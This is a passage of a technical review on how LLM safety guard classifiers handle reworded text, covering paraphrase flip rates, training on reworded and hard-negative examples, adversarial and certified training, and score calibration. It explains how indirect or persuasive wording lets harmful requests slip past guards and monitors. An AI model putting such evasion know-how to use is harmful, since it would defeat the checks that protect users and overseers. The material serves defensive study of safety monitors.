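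The table gives the results for the skewness rule, in percent. The average flip rate is again the unweighted mean of the rates in the three score bands.

| Guard | Average flip rate | Flips, original rated unsafe | Flips, original rated safe | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 44.5 → 24.7 | 59.1 → 50.0 | 0.5 → 1.6 | 72.5 → 74.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 50.9 → 18.2 | 79.5 → 36.8 | 1.3 → 2.9 | 68.7 → 72.0 |
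| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 27.9 → 9.1 | 79.7 → 65.4 | 1.5 → 2.3 | 80.8 → 82.9 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 28.4 → 15.2 | 67.4 → 46.8 | 4.3 → 3.6 | 79.9 → 79.8 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8 → 15.7 | 59.4 → 35.7 | 1.1 → 1.8 | 47.7 → 49.1 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0 → 6.5 | 63.6 → 33.8 | 0.8 → 3.6 | 48.0 → 49.1 |

The average flip rate fell in all six guards, and accuracy rose in five. However, the flip rate among replies rated safe, by far the largest group, also rose in five.

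Training also seems to have moved many replies from one group to another. For the smaller Llama Guard, the unrounded flip rates among replies rated unsafe are 79.49% before training and 36.78% after, which match 31 of 39 replies and 32 of 87. If those are the real counts, the number of replies that flipped in this group hardly changed, and the rate fell because the guard rated more than twice as many replies unsafe after training. For the larger Granite Guardian, the same reasoning gives 47 of 59 replies before training and 66 of 101 after. A total of about 2,050 replies would fit the smaller Llama Guard's published rates. In that case, the share of all its replies with at least one flip rose from about 2.8% to 4.3%, even though the average over the bands fell by almost two thirds.

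A general shift towards "unsafe" might also explain part of the gain in accuracy. Pinneri and Louizos attribute the gain to a change in what the guards had learned, because temperature scaling can't change any verdict at a threshold of 0.5. But lowering every probability of "safe" does change verdicts, and it raises accuracy if a guard has been missing many unsafe replies.

Some of their examples fit this interpretation. After training, rewording "Don't let anyone in." as "Prevent any unauthorized access." no longer flips the larger Llama Guard's verdict, but the guard rates both of these apparently harmless sentences unsafe, giving them probabilities of 0.12 and 0.44. The result is better for the demeaning statement about people with mental disabilities. The trained guard now rates both the original (0.09) and its Shakespearean version (0.41) unsafe.

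Calibration improved in four guards and got worse in two. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 28.3% to 18.5% in the smaller Llama Guard, from 25.6% to 18.3% in the larger, and by 4 to 6 points in the ShieldGemma models. It rose from 4.7% to 8.9% in the smaller Granite Guardian and from 8.7% to 12.7% in the larger. The likely reason is that training made the guards less confident, which helps an overconfident guard, but the Granite models were already fairly well calibrated. Temperature scaling supports this explanation, since the best correction for the trained Granite models made their scores more extreme.

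Pinneri and Louizos also tested the trained guards on the same four styles, which were absent from training. Of the 18 flip rates (three bands for each of six guards), 14 fell and 4 rose. Three of the four increases were among confidently safe replies. The rate rose from 6.5% to 10.0% in the larger Llama Guard, from 13.3% to 17.0% in the smaller one, and from 18.9% to 26.9% in the larger Granite Guardian. These three guards would wrongly flag harmless text in an unfamiliar style more often after the training than before, unless the rewriting itself had added something objectionable.

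### How plainly a request is worded

Sripad Karne's *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* tested guards and activation-based monitors on 647 harmful requests, each in three versions that differ in how plainly they name the harm. Every monitor flagged the same requests less often when the wording was less explicit.

To find out whether explicitness itself affects a verdict, Karne changed the activations inside Qwen3Guard 8B while leaving the text alone. For half the requests, Karne calculated the average shift in activations from the least explicit version to the most explicit one, at each of eight layers. Let e be the direction of that shift, with length 1, and s its average size. Karne then changed the activations of every token in the least explicit versions of the other requests:

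$$h' = h + \alpha\, s\, e$$

Setting α = 1 moves the activations as far as rewriting a request bluntly does on average. The table shows what percentage of the requests that the chat model Gemma 4 31B had answered in that wording were flagged by the guard.

| α | Explicitness direction | Same, harm component removed | Direction from harmless requests | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
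| 0.2 | 57 | 40 | 47 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 91 | 57 | 70 | 28 |
| 1 | 100 | 85 | 96 | 26 |

The random direction had almost no effect, so disturbance alone doesn't explain the guard's reaction. For the third column, Karne removed the part of the shift that ran along the guard's own harm direction (the average difference between its activations for harmful and harmless prompts), and much of the effect remained. For the fourth column, Karne calculated the bluntness direction from 450 harmless requests reworded at the same three levels. That direction was still enough to make the guard flag nearly every harmful request.

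The test covers one guard, and removing one direction doesn't remove all information about harm. Karne also applied the push only to harmful requests. If explicitness alone determined the verdict, the same push should make the guard flag harmless requests too. But the push may change the verdict only when a request already contains other evidence of harm.

### Rewording one label or both

Karne then trained Qwen3Guard on different combinations of reworded requests, using 450 of the 647 harmful requests and keeping the other 197 for testing. Each trained guard was a LoRA adapter, and the results are averages over three training runs. Karne reset every guard's threshold so that the guard flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

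The table shows recall on 105 of the held-out requests that Gemma had answered, in the least explicit wording. The next two columns show false-positive rates, first on ordinary harmless prompts in indirect wording, then on the harmless prompts in XSTest, which contain alarming words. The last column shows average recall on 24 other sets of harmful prompts. "Ordinary prompts" are harmless WildChat prompts in their original wording.

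| Training data | Recall | False positives, indirect (%) | False positives, XSTest (%) | Recall on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untouched guard) | 0.24 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.44 |
| Harmful requests in original wording, ordinary prompts | 0.42 | 0.2 | 13.7 | 0.46 |
| Reworded harmful requests, ordinary prompts | 0.98 | 16.1 | 11.2 | 0.64 |
| Reworded harmful requests, reworded harmless prompts | 0.89 | 1.1 | 9.4 | 0.55 |

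The second row shows that most of the improvement in recall came from the rewording, not from extra training on harmful requests. Rewording the same 450 requests raised recall from 0.42 to 0.98. But all the indirectly worded examples used to train the guard on reworded requests were labeled "unsafe", and it flagged 16.1% of harmless prompts in that wording, compared with 0.7% in their original wording.

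When Karne reworded the harmless prompts in the same way, the false-positive rate on indirect prompts fell to 1.1%. Recall dropped to 0.89, but the original guard reached only 0.68 even with its threshold loosened to flag 10% of ordinary prompts.

The recall figures are probably somewhat too high, because the same procedure produced the rewordings for training and testing. The gain from training on both labels was 11 points on the 24 outside sets, compared with 65 on the held-out requests. Of the 24 outside sets, 21 are variations on a single benchmark, SORRY-Bench, so they are not 24 independent tests.

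Llama Guard 3 8B showed the same pattern with larger side effects. Its recall rose from 0.05 to 0.99 after training with only the harmful requests reworded, and to 0.90 after training with both harmful and harmless requests reworded. The first version wrongly flagged 38% of indirect harmless prompts, and the second flagged 1.3%. On XSTest, however, the second version flagged 30% of the harmless prompts, up from 1.6% before training.

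### Hard negatives

After training on reworded versions of both the harmful and the harmless examples, the classifier still flagged harmless prompts that contained alarming words. Training on the original requests caused even more of these false alarms, so the rewording wasn't the cause. The harmful training requests contained alarming words and the harmless ones mostly didn't, so the classifier learned to treat such words as evidence of harm.

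A common remedy is to add hard negatives, which are safe examples that resemble unsafe ones. Karne added 1,350 of them from OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless prompts that models often refuse by mistake. When the harmful training requests kept their original wording, recall fell from 0.42 to 0.04. When both the harmful and the safe examples were reworded, recall on the held-out requests stayed at 0.91, but average recall on the other sets fell from 0.55 to 0.44, the same level as the guard without additional training. On the sets of persuasively worded requests, it fell from 0.36 to 0.04. The false positive rate on XSTest fell by only about a percentage point.

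Karne explains that OR-Bench prompts are themselves indirect and close to harmful topics. Adding them to the original harmful requests produced training data for the guard in which indirect wording almost always had the label "safe". The word-counting classifier from earlier in this report can reproduce the pattern if it treats indirect wording as a single word. The table assumes that the original harmful requests and the ordinary prompts contain no indirect wording, though some do. The counts include the copies Karne added to keep the two labels equally frequent.

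| Training data | Indirect texts labelled unsafe | Indirect texts labelled safe | Added to the logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only harmful requests reworded | 450 | 0 | 6.1 |
| Both reworded | 450 | 450 | 0 |
| Original requests plus OR-Bench | 0 | 1,350 | −7.2 |
| Both reworded plus OR-Bench | 900 | 1,800 | −0.7 |

A positive value predicts false alarms on indirect text and a negative value predicts misses, and these predictions were correct in each case. The real effects are smaller than the first and third values suggest because a guard also uses other evidence. The last row shows a slight bias towards "safe". This may explain why the guard trained on both kinds of rewording kept its recall on requests like those in its training data but lost recall on less familiar ones, where it had less other evidence to offset the bias.

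### Matched negatives and distillation

Karne got better results by adding 450 safe requests whose plain wording contains an alarming word, each written at the same three levels of explicitness as the harmful requests. These give the guard examples of alarming words labeled "safe" and, unlike the OR-Bench prompts, don't tie that label to one way of phrasing a request. Adding these matched negatives to training data that already contained reworded safe and harmful examples lowered the false positive rate on XSTest from 9.4% to 6.8%.

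These examples had to be added to the other reworded harmless prompts. When Karne replaced the other prompts with them, the guard gave 7% to 11% of ordinary prompts an unsafe score near 1. Keeping false positives at 1% then required a threshold of 0.9995, and recall fell to 0.40. Apparently, the guard could no longer recognize ordinary harmless text because its training data contained none.

The final version also used distillation, which trains one model to reproduce another's outputs. Here the model to imitate was the untouched guard, and only on harmless texts. The loss for each text was

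$$L = -\ln p(y \mid x) + w \sum_k s_k \ln \frac{s_k}{t_k}$$

where s and t are the probabilities that the new guard and the untouched one give to each label k. The weight w is 1 for harmless texts and 0 for harmful ones. Suppose that there are two labels and the untouched guard gave a harmless text an unsafe score of 0.02. If the new guard gives it 0.03, the added penalty is only 0.002. If it gives 0.30, the penalty is 0.58.

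With distillation, false positives on XSTest fell further, from 6.8% to 4.8%. The individual steps are uncertain because XSTest has only 250 harmless prompts, and the 95% confidence intervals for these two figures overlap widely. Recall on the held-out requests was almost unchanged at 0.88, but recall on persuasively worded requests dropped from 0.36 to 0.23. Distillation therefore reduced errors on harmless requests but increased them on harmful ones. In Llama Guard 3, the same recipe cut false positives on XSTest from 30% to 13% and slightly raised recall on the other sets.

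### A style under one label becomes a cue

Karne concludes that any style that appears under only one label in the training data becomes a shortcut. Several errors described earlier arose this way, including those of the guards that treated refusal language as proof of a harmless reply. The conclusion also suggests a risk in ordinary augmentation. Kasundra and colleagues mention typing errors and paraphrases in two descriptions of their data, once in connection with unsafe content specifically and once in connection with the training data in general. If a developer added typing errors mostly to unsafe examples, the guard could learn to treat bad typing as a sign of unsafe content.

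The remedy is to give safe and unsafe examples the same mixture of styles. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, tried to do this for individual words. In many public safety datasets, the words alone reveal the label. To avoid this in the training data for their probes, they had Claude write more than 520,000 pairs of requests, one harmful and one harmless, that shared as many words as possible. In the median pair, seven words differ.

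While Claude wrote the pairs, a program tracked how many had each word only in the harmful request and how many had it only in the harmless one. Once the difference between a word's two counts reached 30, the program listed the word for use in later pairs, in the kind of request with the lower count. It updated the lists every minute.

Even so, large imbalances in word use built up. Pairs with "never" only in the harmful request outnumbered pairs with it only in the harmless request by 13,896. For "own", the harmless requests led by 14,815 pairs. Wu and Wei then edited about half of the one-sided pairs for the six most unbalanced groups of words, which reduced the differences to 7,377 for "never" and 5,988 for "own". Those are only 1.4% and 1.1% of all pairs, but a classifier can still use these words as clues whenever they occur.

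Balancing training examples for words doesn't also balance them for style, or the reverse. A tone or type of sentence can still appear mostly under one label after a list of words has been balanced. Karne's reworded requests were balanced for explicitness, but alarming words still predicted the label. Wu and Wei didn't train a probe on unbalanced pairs for comparison, so their results don't show how much the balancing reduced sensitivity to wording.

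In another dataset, Wu and Wei paired each request or reply with two clauses from a content policy, one that it violates and one that it doesn't. Each text therefore appears once under each label, so a classifier can only tell the two cases apart by comparing the text with the clause.

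## Adversarial training and provable guarantees

Augmentation trains a guard on whichever rewordings a developer produces. Adversarial training searches for the ones the guard currently gets most wrong and trains on those. A related approach is to prove that no rewording of a certain kind can change the guard's verdict. Both approaches can work well on the rewordings they consider, but there is little evidence that adversarial training makes guard models steadier under everyday rewording, and no proof covers a freely rewritten sentence.

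### The worst rewording instead of the average one

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes adversarial training as two nested problems. For a text classifier, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\,\max_{x' \in S(x)} -\ln p_\theta(y \mid x')\Bigr]$$

where θ stands for the classifier's weights, y is the correct label of the text x, and S(x) is the set of permitted variants of x. The inner maximisation finds the variant with the highest loss, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to lower that loss. The developer has to define S(x) first, and the objective ignores every variant outside it.

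The three versions of the unsafe text in the previous section had unsafe scores of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.30, which give losses of 0.11, 0.51 and 1.20. Augmentation minimises the average loss, 0.61, while adversarial training minimises the largest, 1.20, and so trains only on the third version. The difference hardly matters with three versions, because random sampling would soon reach the third one too, but it matters when the set is huge. If one permitted variant in 10,000 fools the guard, four random picks will include such a variant only 0.04% of the time.

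Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, compared training methods for classifiers that label film reviews as positive or negative. They allowed substitutions from a list of similar words, which gave the median review 10³¹ variants, and used a search program to look for variants that changed the classifier's verdict. After the search, the best normally trained model was right on about 10% of reviews, the best model trained with four random variants per review on 35%, and the best model trained against an estimate of the worst case on 75%. Raising the number of random variants to as many as 64 did not close the gap.

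As with flip rates, the worst case matters most when someone can try many phrasings. For a single phrasing, the average case matters more, and augmentation is already meant to improve it.

### Three kinds of permitted set

A list of synonyms is the most explicit way to define the set of allowed changes. Jia and colleagues allowed each word up to eight substitutes, its nearest neighbours in a space of word vectors built to keep antonyms apart. A search program can approximate the worst case by repeatedly changing and combining a population of altered reviews. This took over three hours for 1,000 reviews, too slow to repeat at every training step, so Jia and colleagues trained on a computed bound on the worst case. The list leaves out insertions, deletions and changes of word order, and nearly half of the 50,000-word vocabulary had no listed substitute.

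Another option is to permit any small change to the embeddings, for example all changes δ with a length of at most ε. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings, the most harmful small change is approximately

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert}$$

For a linear probe, this gradient step is exact and lowers the logit difference of an unsafe text by ε times the length of w. In a deep network, the gradient is only accurate nearby, so developers take several small steps. The method takes little compute, but the shifted vectors usually don't correspond to any word. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues point out in *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) that the neighbourhoods around the original vectors carry no semantic meaning. "Recondite" may lie well outside a small neighbourhood of "obscure", and a paraphrase with a different number of tokens can't be in the neighbourhood.

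The third option is to let a language model write the variants. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, trained a generator and a guard called DuoGuard against each other:

$$\min_{p_\theta}\,\max_{p_\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p_\phi}\bigl[-\ln p_\theta(y \mid x')\bigr] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(p_\phi \,\Vert\, p_{\text{ref}})$$

The last term penalises the generator for departing from a reference model. For a fixed guard, the best generator writes each variant with a probability proportional to

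$$p_{\text{ref}}(x')\; p_\theta(y \mid x')^{-1/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to produce two variants, and the guard gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on the first and 0.1 on the second. With β = 1, the generator produces the second variant 9 times as often as the first, and with β = 0.5, 81 times as often. With a very large β, it produces both equally often, which is ordinary augmentation. Lowering β therefore moves training from the average case towards the worst case.

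Deng and colleagues prove that, for a suitable β, alternating updates to the guard and the generator converge to an equilibrium in which neither can improve alone. The proof treats both as unrestricted probability distributions, which real networks are not. In practice the generator writes eight variants of each training text, and the guard trains on the ones it misclassified, so it gets no training on wording the generator never produces. The generator can also make a text count as misclassified by changing its meaning so that the original label no longer fits. In *CHILLGuard* (2026), a Chinese guard trained in three such rounds, the generator also rates the quality of its own texts from 1 to 5, which helps only if it can detect its own failures.

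DuoGuard has 0.5 billion parameters and an average F1 of 74.9% on six English benchmarks, compared with 63.4% for Llama Guard 3 8B. Excluding one of the six, RTP-LX, shrinks the lead from 11.5 points to 5.2. Extra training rounds helped most in Spanish and German, but the new texts were about 87% non-English, compared with 19% of the original data. The ablation study varies the languages and the number of rounds but does not compare misclassified texts with randomly chosen ones, so the gain may come from having more text in those languages.

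### A generator rewarded for the guard's mistakes

In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues at Apple (2025) report the effect of each step separately for a guard with only 300 million parameters. In one experiment they added a million queries written by a language model, half of them safe and half unsafe, including 200,000 paraphrases of existing queries. In another they removed probable labelling errors from the training data. To find these errors, they trained the guard with an objective that spreads out the losses of individual examples, so that the errors form a separate group with high losses.

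The adversarial part starts with a trained guard, which computes its loss on every training text. Ilin and colleagues discard the fifth with the highest losses as likely errors and keep those of the remainder whose loss is above the average for the whole dataset. They fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter generator on these hard examples, have it write 10,000 new texts, and train the guard on them. Reinforcement learning then pushes the generator further. For each text it writes, the reward is the guard's loss r, measured relative to the rest of the batch:

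$$R_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}, \qquad r_i = -\ln p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Suppose the generator writes four texts labelled "unsafe", and the guard gives them unsafe scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.10. The losses are 0.05, 0.11, 0.51 and 2.30, and the rewards are −0.75, −0.69, −0.25 and 1.70. The update makes the generator more likely to write texts like the fourth, with a penalty for moving too far from its previous version. The generator then writes another 10,000 texts for the guard to train on, and the cycle can repeat.

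The fourth text might be a hard unsafe request or a harmless one with the wrong label, and the reward is the same in both cases. Ilin and colleagues read the generated texts and found that the generator had learned to produce unsafe text when asked for safe text, and safe text when asked for unsafe text, so a guard trained on its output learns the wrong labels.

The table shows F1 in percent before and after each step. The generator steps start from a guard trained on three cleaned datasets combined, so their starting values differ from those of the first two experiments.

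| Benchmark | Million added queries | Data cleaning | Texts from the fine-tuned generator | First reinforcement round | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 63.2 → 64.7 | 63.2 → 64.8 | 59.5 → 61.5 | not reported | not reported |
| ToxicChat | 49.2 → 55.4 | 49.2 → 58.9 | 68.6 → 57.2 | 57.2 → 56.6 | 56.6 → 47.0 |
| HarmBench | 84.6 → 88.1 | 84.6 → 98.8 | 83.9 → 87.4 | not reported | not reported |
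| WildGuard | 82.9 → 85.5 | 82.9 → 86.7 | 81.8 → 84.8 | not reported | not reported |

Cleaning helped on every benchmark, at least as much as adding a million new queries did. Its biggest gain was on HarmBench, which contains only unsafe prompts, so a guard that flagged everything would score 100%. Differences of a few points may also be noise. With 100,000 added queries instead of a million, F1 on WildGuard fell to 77.6%.

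Training on texts from the fine-tuned generator slightly improved the guard's results on three benchmarks but lowered its F1 on ToxicChat by 11 points. The area under the precision–recall curve, which does not depend on a threshold, rose from 0.74 to 0.78 on ToxicChat. The guard had become better at ranking those prompts, so a new threshold might have recovered much of the lost F1. The second reinforcement round lowered the area too, to 0.69, so a badly placed threshold can't fully explain the result there.

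The best ToxicChat result came from a different filter, which kept only synthetic texts whose embeddings resembled those of real ToxicChat examples. It raised F1 from 55% to 77% by making the training data more like the benchmark rather than more difficult. Ilin and colleagues say that augmentation and adversarial training let a small guard match larger ones, but their results give much stronger evidence for cleaning and filtering than for reinforcement learning. They did not test whether the guard gave the same verdict after a text was reworded.

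### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic relies on variety in the training data more than on a generator trained against the current guard. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) follows the data recipe of *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The recipe begins with a constitution, a list of restricted kinds of content and permitted ones, such as explanations of high-school chemistry. A language model without safety training writes queries and replies for each category. Other steps translate and paraphrase these texts, apply known attack techniques, and combine several of these changes. A model also writes new attacks from descriptions of known ones, and collections of harmless queries help to limit false alarms. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, adding more kinds of transformation generally improved recall at a fixed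 false-positive rate.

The 2026 system adds a linear probe. To train it, Cunningham and colleagues average its logits over 16 consecutive tokens, so a single odd token whose logit jumps by 8 raises the average by only 0.5. They also weight the loss at each position t by

$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)}$$

where z̄ is the averaged logit and τ controls how strongly the highest logits dominate. A conversation has one label, even if only its end is harmful. The weighting lets the probe score the harmless opening as harmless without much penalty, while a confident false alarm costs a lot. A quarter of the training data was enough, and more did not improve the probe.

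In use, the probe screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. The table shows what this system and its predecessors cost.

| System | Computation (earlier system = 100) | Production traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and replies | 100 | 0.073 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036 |
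| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.050 |

Cunningham and colleagues compare their system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported for an earlier design. Their own version of that design refused only 0.073%, so the new system's rate is about a third lower, though slightly higher than those of the two systems before it in their table. The larger gain is in computation. All these rates include correct refusals, so fewer requests were wrongly refused than the rates imply. The rates are also averages over all users. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did, so a chemist is more likely than the average user to be wrongly refused.

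An early prototype refused about 44% of traffic. Sharma and colleagues then lengthened the list of permitted content, reset the thresholds and varied the training data more. With these improvements and the prototype's constitution, the refusal rate was about 1.7%. The 0.38% increase in refusals came from a classifier with a different constitution, aimed at chemical weapons.

### Bounds over a synonym list

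Adversarial training gives no assurance that the search found the worst variant. Certified training does, by calculating a limit that no permitted variant can exceed. Jia and colleagues used interval bounds. For each word, they take the smallest box that contains the vectors of the word and its listed substitutes. If every input to a linear layer lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u, the lowest possible output is

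$$z_{\min} = \sum_i \min(w_i l_i,\, w_i u_i) + b$$

Suppose a word and its two substitutes have the vectors (2, 1), (1, 2) and (1.5, 1.5), and a classifier adds the two numbers to the logit difference. Each word adds 3. The box around the vectors runs from 1 to 2 in both directions, so it also contains (1, 1), and the lower bound on the word's contribution is 2. If the rest of the text contributes −1, the logit difference is at least 1 and the unsafe score is at least 0.73, so no listed substitute can take the text below a threshold of 0.5. If the rest contributes −2.5, the bound on the logit difference is −0.5 and the proof fails, although the true score is 0.62 with any of the three words. A certificate is always correct, but the proof can fail even when no listed substitute would take the text below the threshold.

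Interval bound propagation is faster than checking every variant of a text separately. Ten words with three options each make 59,049 texts, but the method needs only ten boxes, each a range of values that covers one word's options. It calculates new bounds at each layer of the model, and training on the final bound makes it tighter. Jia and colleagues' best model was proven to classify every variant correctly for 74.2% of test reviews. The search program found no misclassified variant for 75.0%, so the true figure lies between the two. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) applied similar bounds to character substitutions.

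The boxes grow with each layer. If their width doubled each time, they would be 4,096 times as wide after twelve layers. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the bounds were already too loose to use with BERT. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem by classifying many random variants of a text and taking the majority vote. If 80% of the votes are for "unsafe" and one substitution can shift the vote by at most 4 percentage points, at least 52% will still be for "unsafe" after any seven substitutions. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) notes that one randomised smoothing method works with any architecture, including models that read pieces of words, as guard models do.

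### Certificates for guard models

No published work appears to certify a current guard model against word substitutions. Kezins and colleagues come closest, but they certify only the last step, from a text's final vector to its score. They trained guards based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, and drew boxes around the vectors of 10,000 harmful texts from ToxiGen. The formula above then gives the lowest score in each box. All three guards failed however the boxes were drawn, because some points in them scored below the threshold.

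This is less informative than it sounds, because some of the harmful texts used to build the boxes had scores between 0.002 and 0.07. A box around a text that the guard misses fails automatically, so an ordinary recall test would have revealed the same weakness.

Kezins and colleagues also fitted bell-shaped distributions to the vectors and calculated that 90% of the distribution lies above the threshold for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. On 100 harmful test texts, however, the guards caught 85, 100 and 86 respectively. The gaps for Llama and BERT suggest that the distributions fit poorly, though the test set is small. The method also does not show where the vector of a reworded text will fall.

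*C-SafeGen* (2026) offers a different kind of guarantee, based on conformal prediction, which uses labelled calibration texts to limit the risk of error. In its standard form, the limit holds on average for new texts drawn from the same distribution as the calibration texts, so it is not guaranteed for a dialect or style missing from them.

### A rewritten sentence is not on the list

Suppose a list gives two substitutes each for "plot", "dull", "acting" and "saved" in "The plot was dull but the acting saved it." A certificate then covers the 81 sentences in S(x), the set of all versions these substitutions allow, including the original. "Good acting rescued a dull plot" means much the same, but its length and word order differ, so it falls outside S(x) and the certificate doesn't guarantee anything about it.

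Suppose a classifier flagged every text with an odd number of words. Its verdicts would be provably stable under any synonym list, because substituting one word for another doesn't change the word count. Yet adding a single "very" to a text would reverse its verdict.

An operator could compute a new certificate for each text that arrives. The certificate would show that the verdict is stable under listed substitutions, but not that it is correct, since nobody has labelled the text yet. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) warn in *Position* that users' expectations of "guaranteed" robustness can themselves create security risks.

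### Accuracy, false alarms and transfer

Certified training lowered the accuracy of Jia and colleagues' classifier on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81% and made training two to four times slower. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports a larger drop for the smoothing method SAFER, from 96% to 82%. One reason is that lists of similar words also link words with different meanings, so a classifier that treats linked words alike loses some of the distinctions it needs. When Jia and colleagues followed the links from word to word, 19,122 words ended up in a single group that contained both "good" and "bad".

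In return, the certified model's confidence became more informative. Of the reviews it classified correctly until the search program altered them, it had been over 70% confident in only 14%, compared with 92% for the normally trained model and 87% for the augmented one. Low confidence on the original text was therefore a useful warning that changes to the wording could cause an error in the certified model, but almost useless for the other two.

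Lowering the threshold to guard against the worst case also causes many more harmless texts to be flagged. Kezins and colleagues also tried thresholds low enough to catch all 100 harmful test texts. The calculated coverage rose from 55% to 100% for BERT and from 90% to 98% for GPT-2. Their published precision implies that, out of 100 harmless texts, the number flagged rose from 6 to 59 for BERT and from 25 to 83 for GPT-2.

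Adding only misclassified texts to the training data may create new shortcuts. For example, if a guard mostly misses politely worded unsafe requests, the added polite examples may all be labelled "unsafe", and the guard could learn to associate politeness with that label. Adding harmless examples may not fix this, because *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* found that hard negatives can introduce their own shortcut. Neither Deng and colleagues nor Ilin and colleagues report balancing the styles of the texts they add.

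Evidence on transfer to new variants is mixed. Sharma and colleagues tested their chemical-weapons classifiers on 5,681 attack attempts that used techniques absent from the training data. The protected system refused over 95% of them, while the model alone refused 14%. That is strong transfer, but they had tuned the thresholds on a collection that seems to have included these attempts. The attempts were also disguised attacks, so the result doesn't show how the classifiers treat ordinary requests in an unusual style. Cunningham and colleagues warn that developers who rely only on synthetic tests can overfit to them, and they recommend regular testing by people.

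## Corrections while the classifier is running

An operator who can't retrain a guard can still adjust its scores, rewrite its input texts, or send its low-confidence verdicts to a person or a stronger model. Adjusting the scores can make the guard's confidence more accurate on average, but it does little for texts with unusual wording. Sending out low-confidence verdicts for review can remove many errors if the guard's confidence drops on the texts it gets wrong.

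### Dividing the log-odds

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of a score p by a positive constant T, the temperature:

$$p_T = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{T}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

An unsafe score of 0.95 has log-odds of 2.94. Dividing the log-odds by a temperature T of 3 reduces them to 0.98 and the score to 0.73. A temperature above 1 moves every score towards 0.5, and one below 1 moves scores towards 0 or 1. Developers choose the T that minimises the negative log-likelihood on a set of labelled texts.

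Temperature scaling divides a score's log-odds by a positive constant T. This can't change a verdict at a threshold of 0.5, because a score is at least 0.5 exactly when its log-odds are at least 0, and the division doesn't change their sign. Verdicts can change at other thresholds. With T = 3, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.73, so a threshold of 0.9 no longer flags it. Lowering the threshold to 0.675, which is what 0.9 becomes under the same scaling, restores every old verdict. Scaling keeps all texts in the same order by score, so it can't help a guard tell safe texts from unsafe ones.

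Temperature scaling can't remove flips between paraphrases either, although it lowered the average flip rate of Pinneri and Louizos's six untrained guards from 36.1% to 21.1%. The number of flips stayed the same, and the rates fell only because replies moved between confidence bands, as in the earlier ShieldGemma example. Suppose a guard gives 1,000 replies a 0.98 probability of being safe and another 10 replies a probability of 0.60, and paraphrasing flips 5 replies in each group. The flip rates are 0.5% in the confidently safe band and 50% in the ambiguous one. With T = 5, 0.98 becomes 0.69, so all 1,010 replies are now ambiguous and the flip rate in that band is 1%, although the same 10 replies flip.

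Calibration improved in most of the guards. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) on BeaverTails, in percent, with and without consistency training.

| Guard | Original | Scaled | Trained | Trained and scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 25.6 | 17.4 | 18.2 | 11.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 28.7 | 18.1 | 18.6 | 12.0 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 8.7 | 8.7 | 13.0 | 4.5 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 4.7 | 5.6 | 9.0 | 7.3 |
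| ShieldGemma 9B | 48.4 | 38.5 | 44.4 | 23.7 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 48.4 | 32.2 | 42.8 | 22.0 |

Combining training and scaling gave the lowest error in every guard except the smaller Granite Guardian, which did best with neither. Pinneri and Louizos also recommend the combination for consistency, but their figures for this are misleading. In the larger Llama Guard, the average flip rate over the bands fell to 1.7% after training and scaling, but 50% of the replies that this guard rated unsafe still flipped under at least one paraphrase, the same share as before scaling.

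A lower ECE isn't always an improvement, as we saw with the guard that guesses at random. The ShieldGemma models were right on fewer than half of the BeaverTails replies, so an extremely high temperature, which gives every verdict a confidence of about 0.5, would have reduced their ECE to about 2%.

Scaling also applies one temperature to all texts, which limits its use for unusual wording. In the first section's example, the guard's confidence is always 0.95, but it is right on 94% of texts overall and only 45% of those in an unfamiliar style. The best temperature for it is about 1.07, which lowers its confidence to 0.94, still 49 points too high for the unfamiliar texts. The operator would need a separate temperature for that style, and labelled texts to fit it.

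### Subtracting the score of an empty text

Contextual calibration needs no labelled texts. It measures which label a guard prefers when there is nothing to judge, for example when the input is a single space, and divides each label's probability by the one measured there. In terms of logit differences, this is a subtraction:

$$d' = d - d_{\text{empty}}$$

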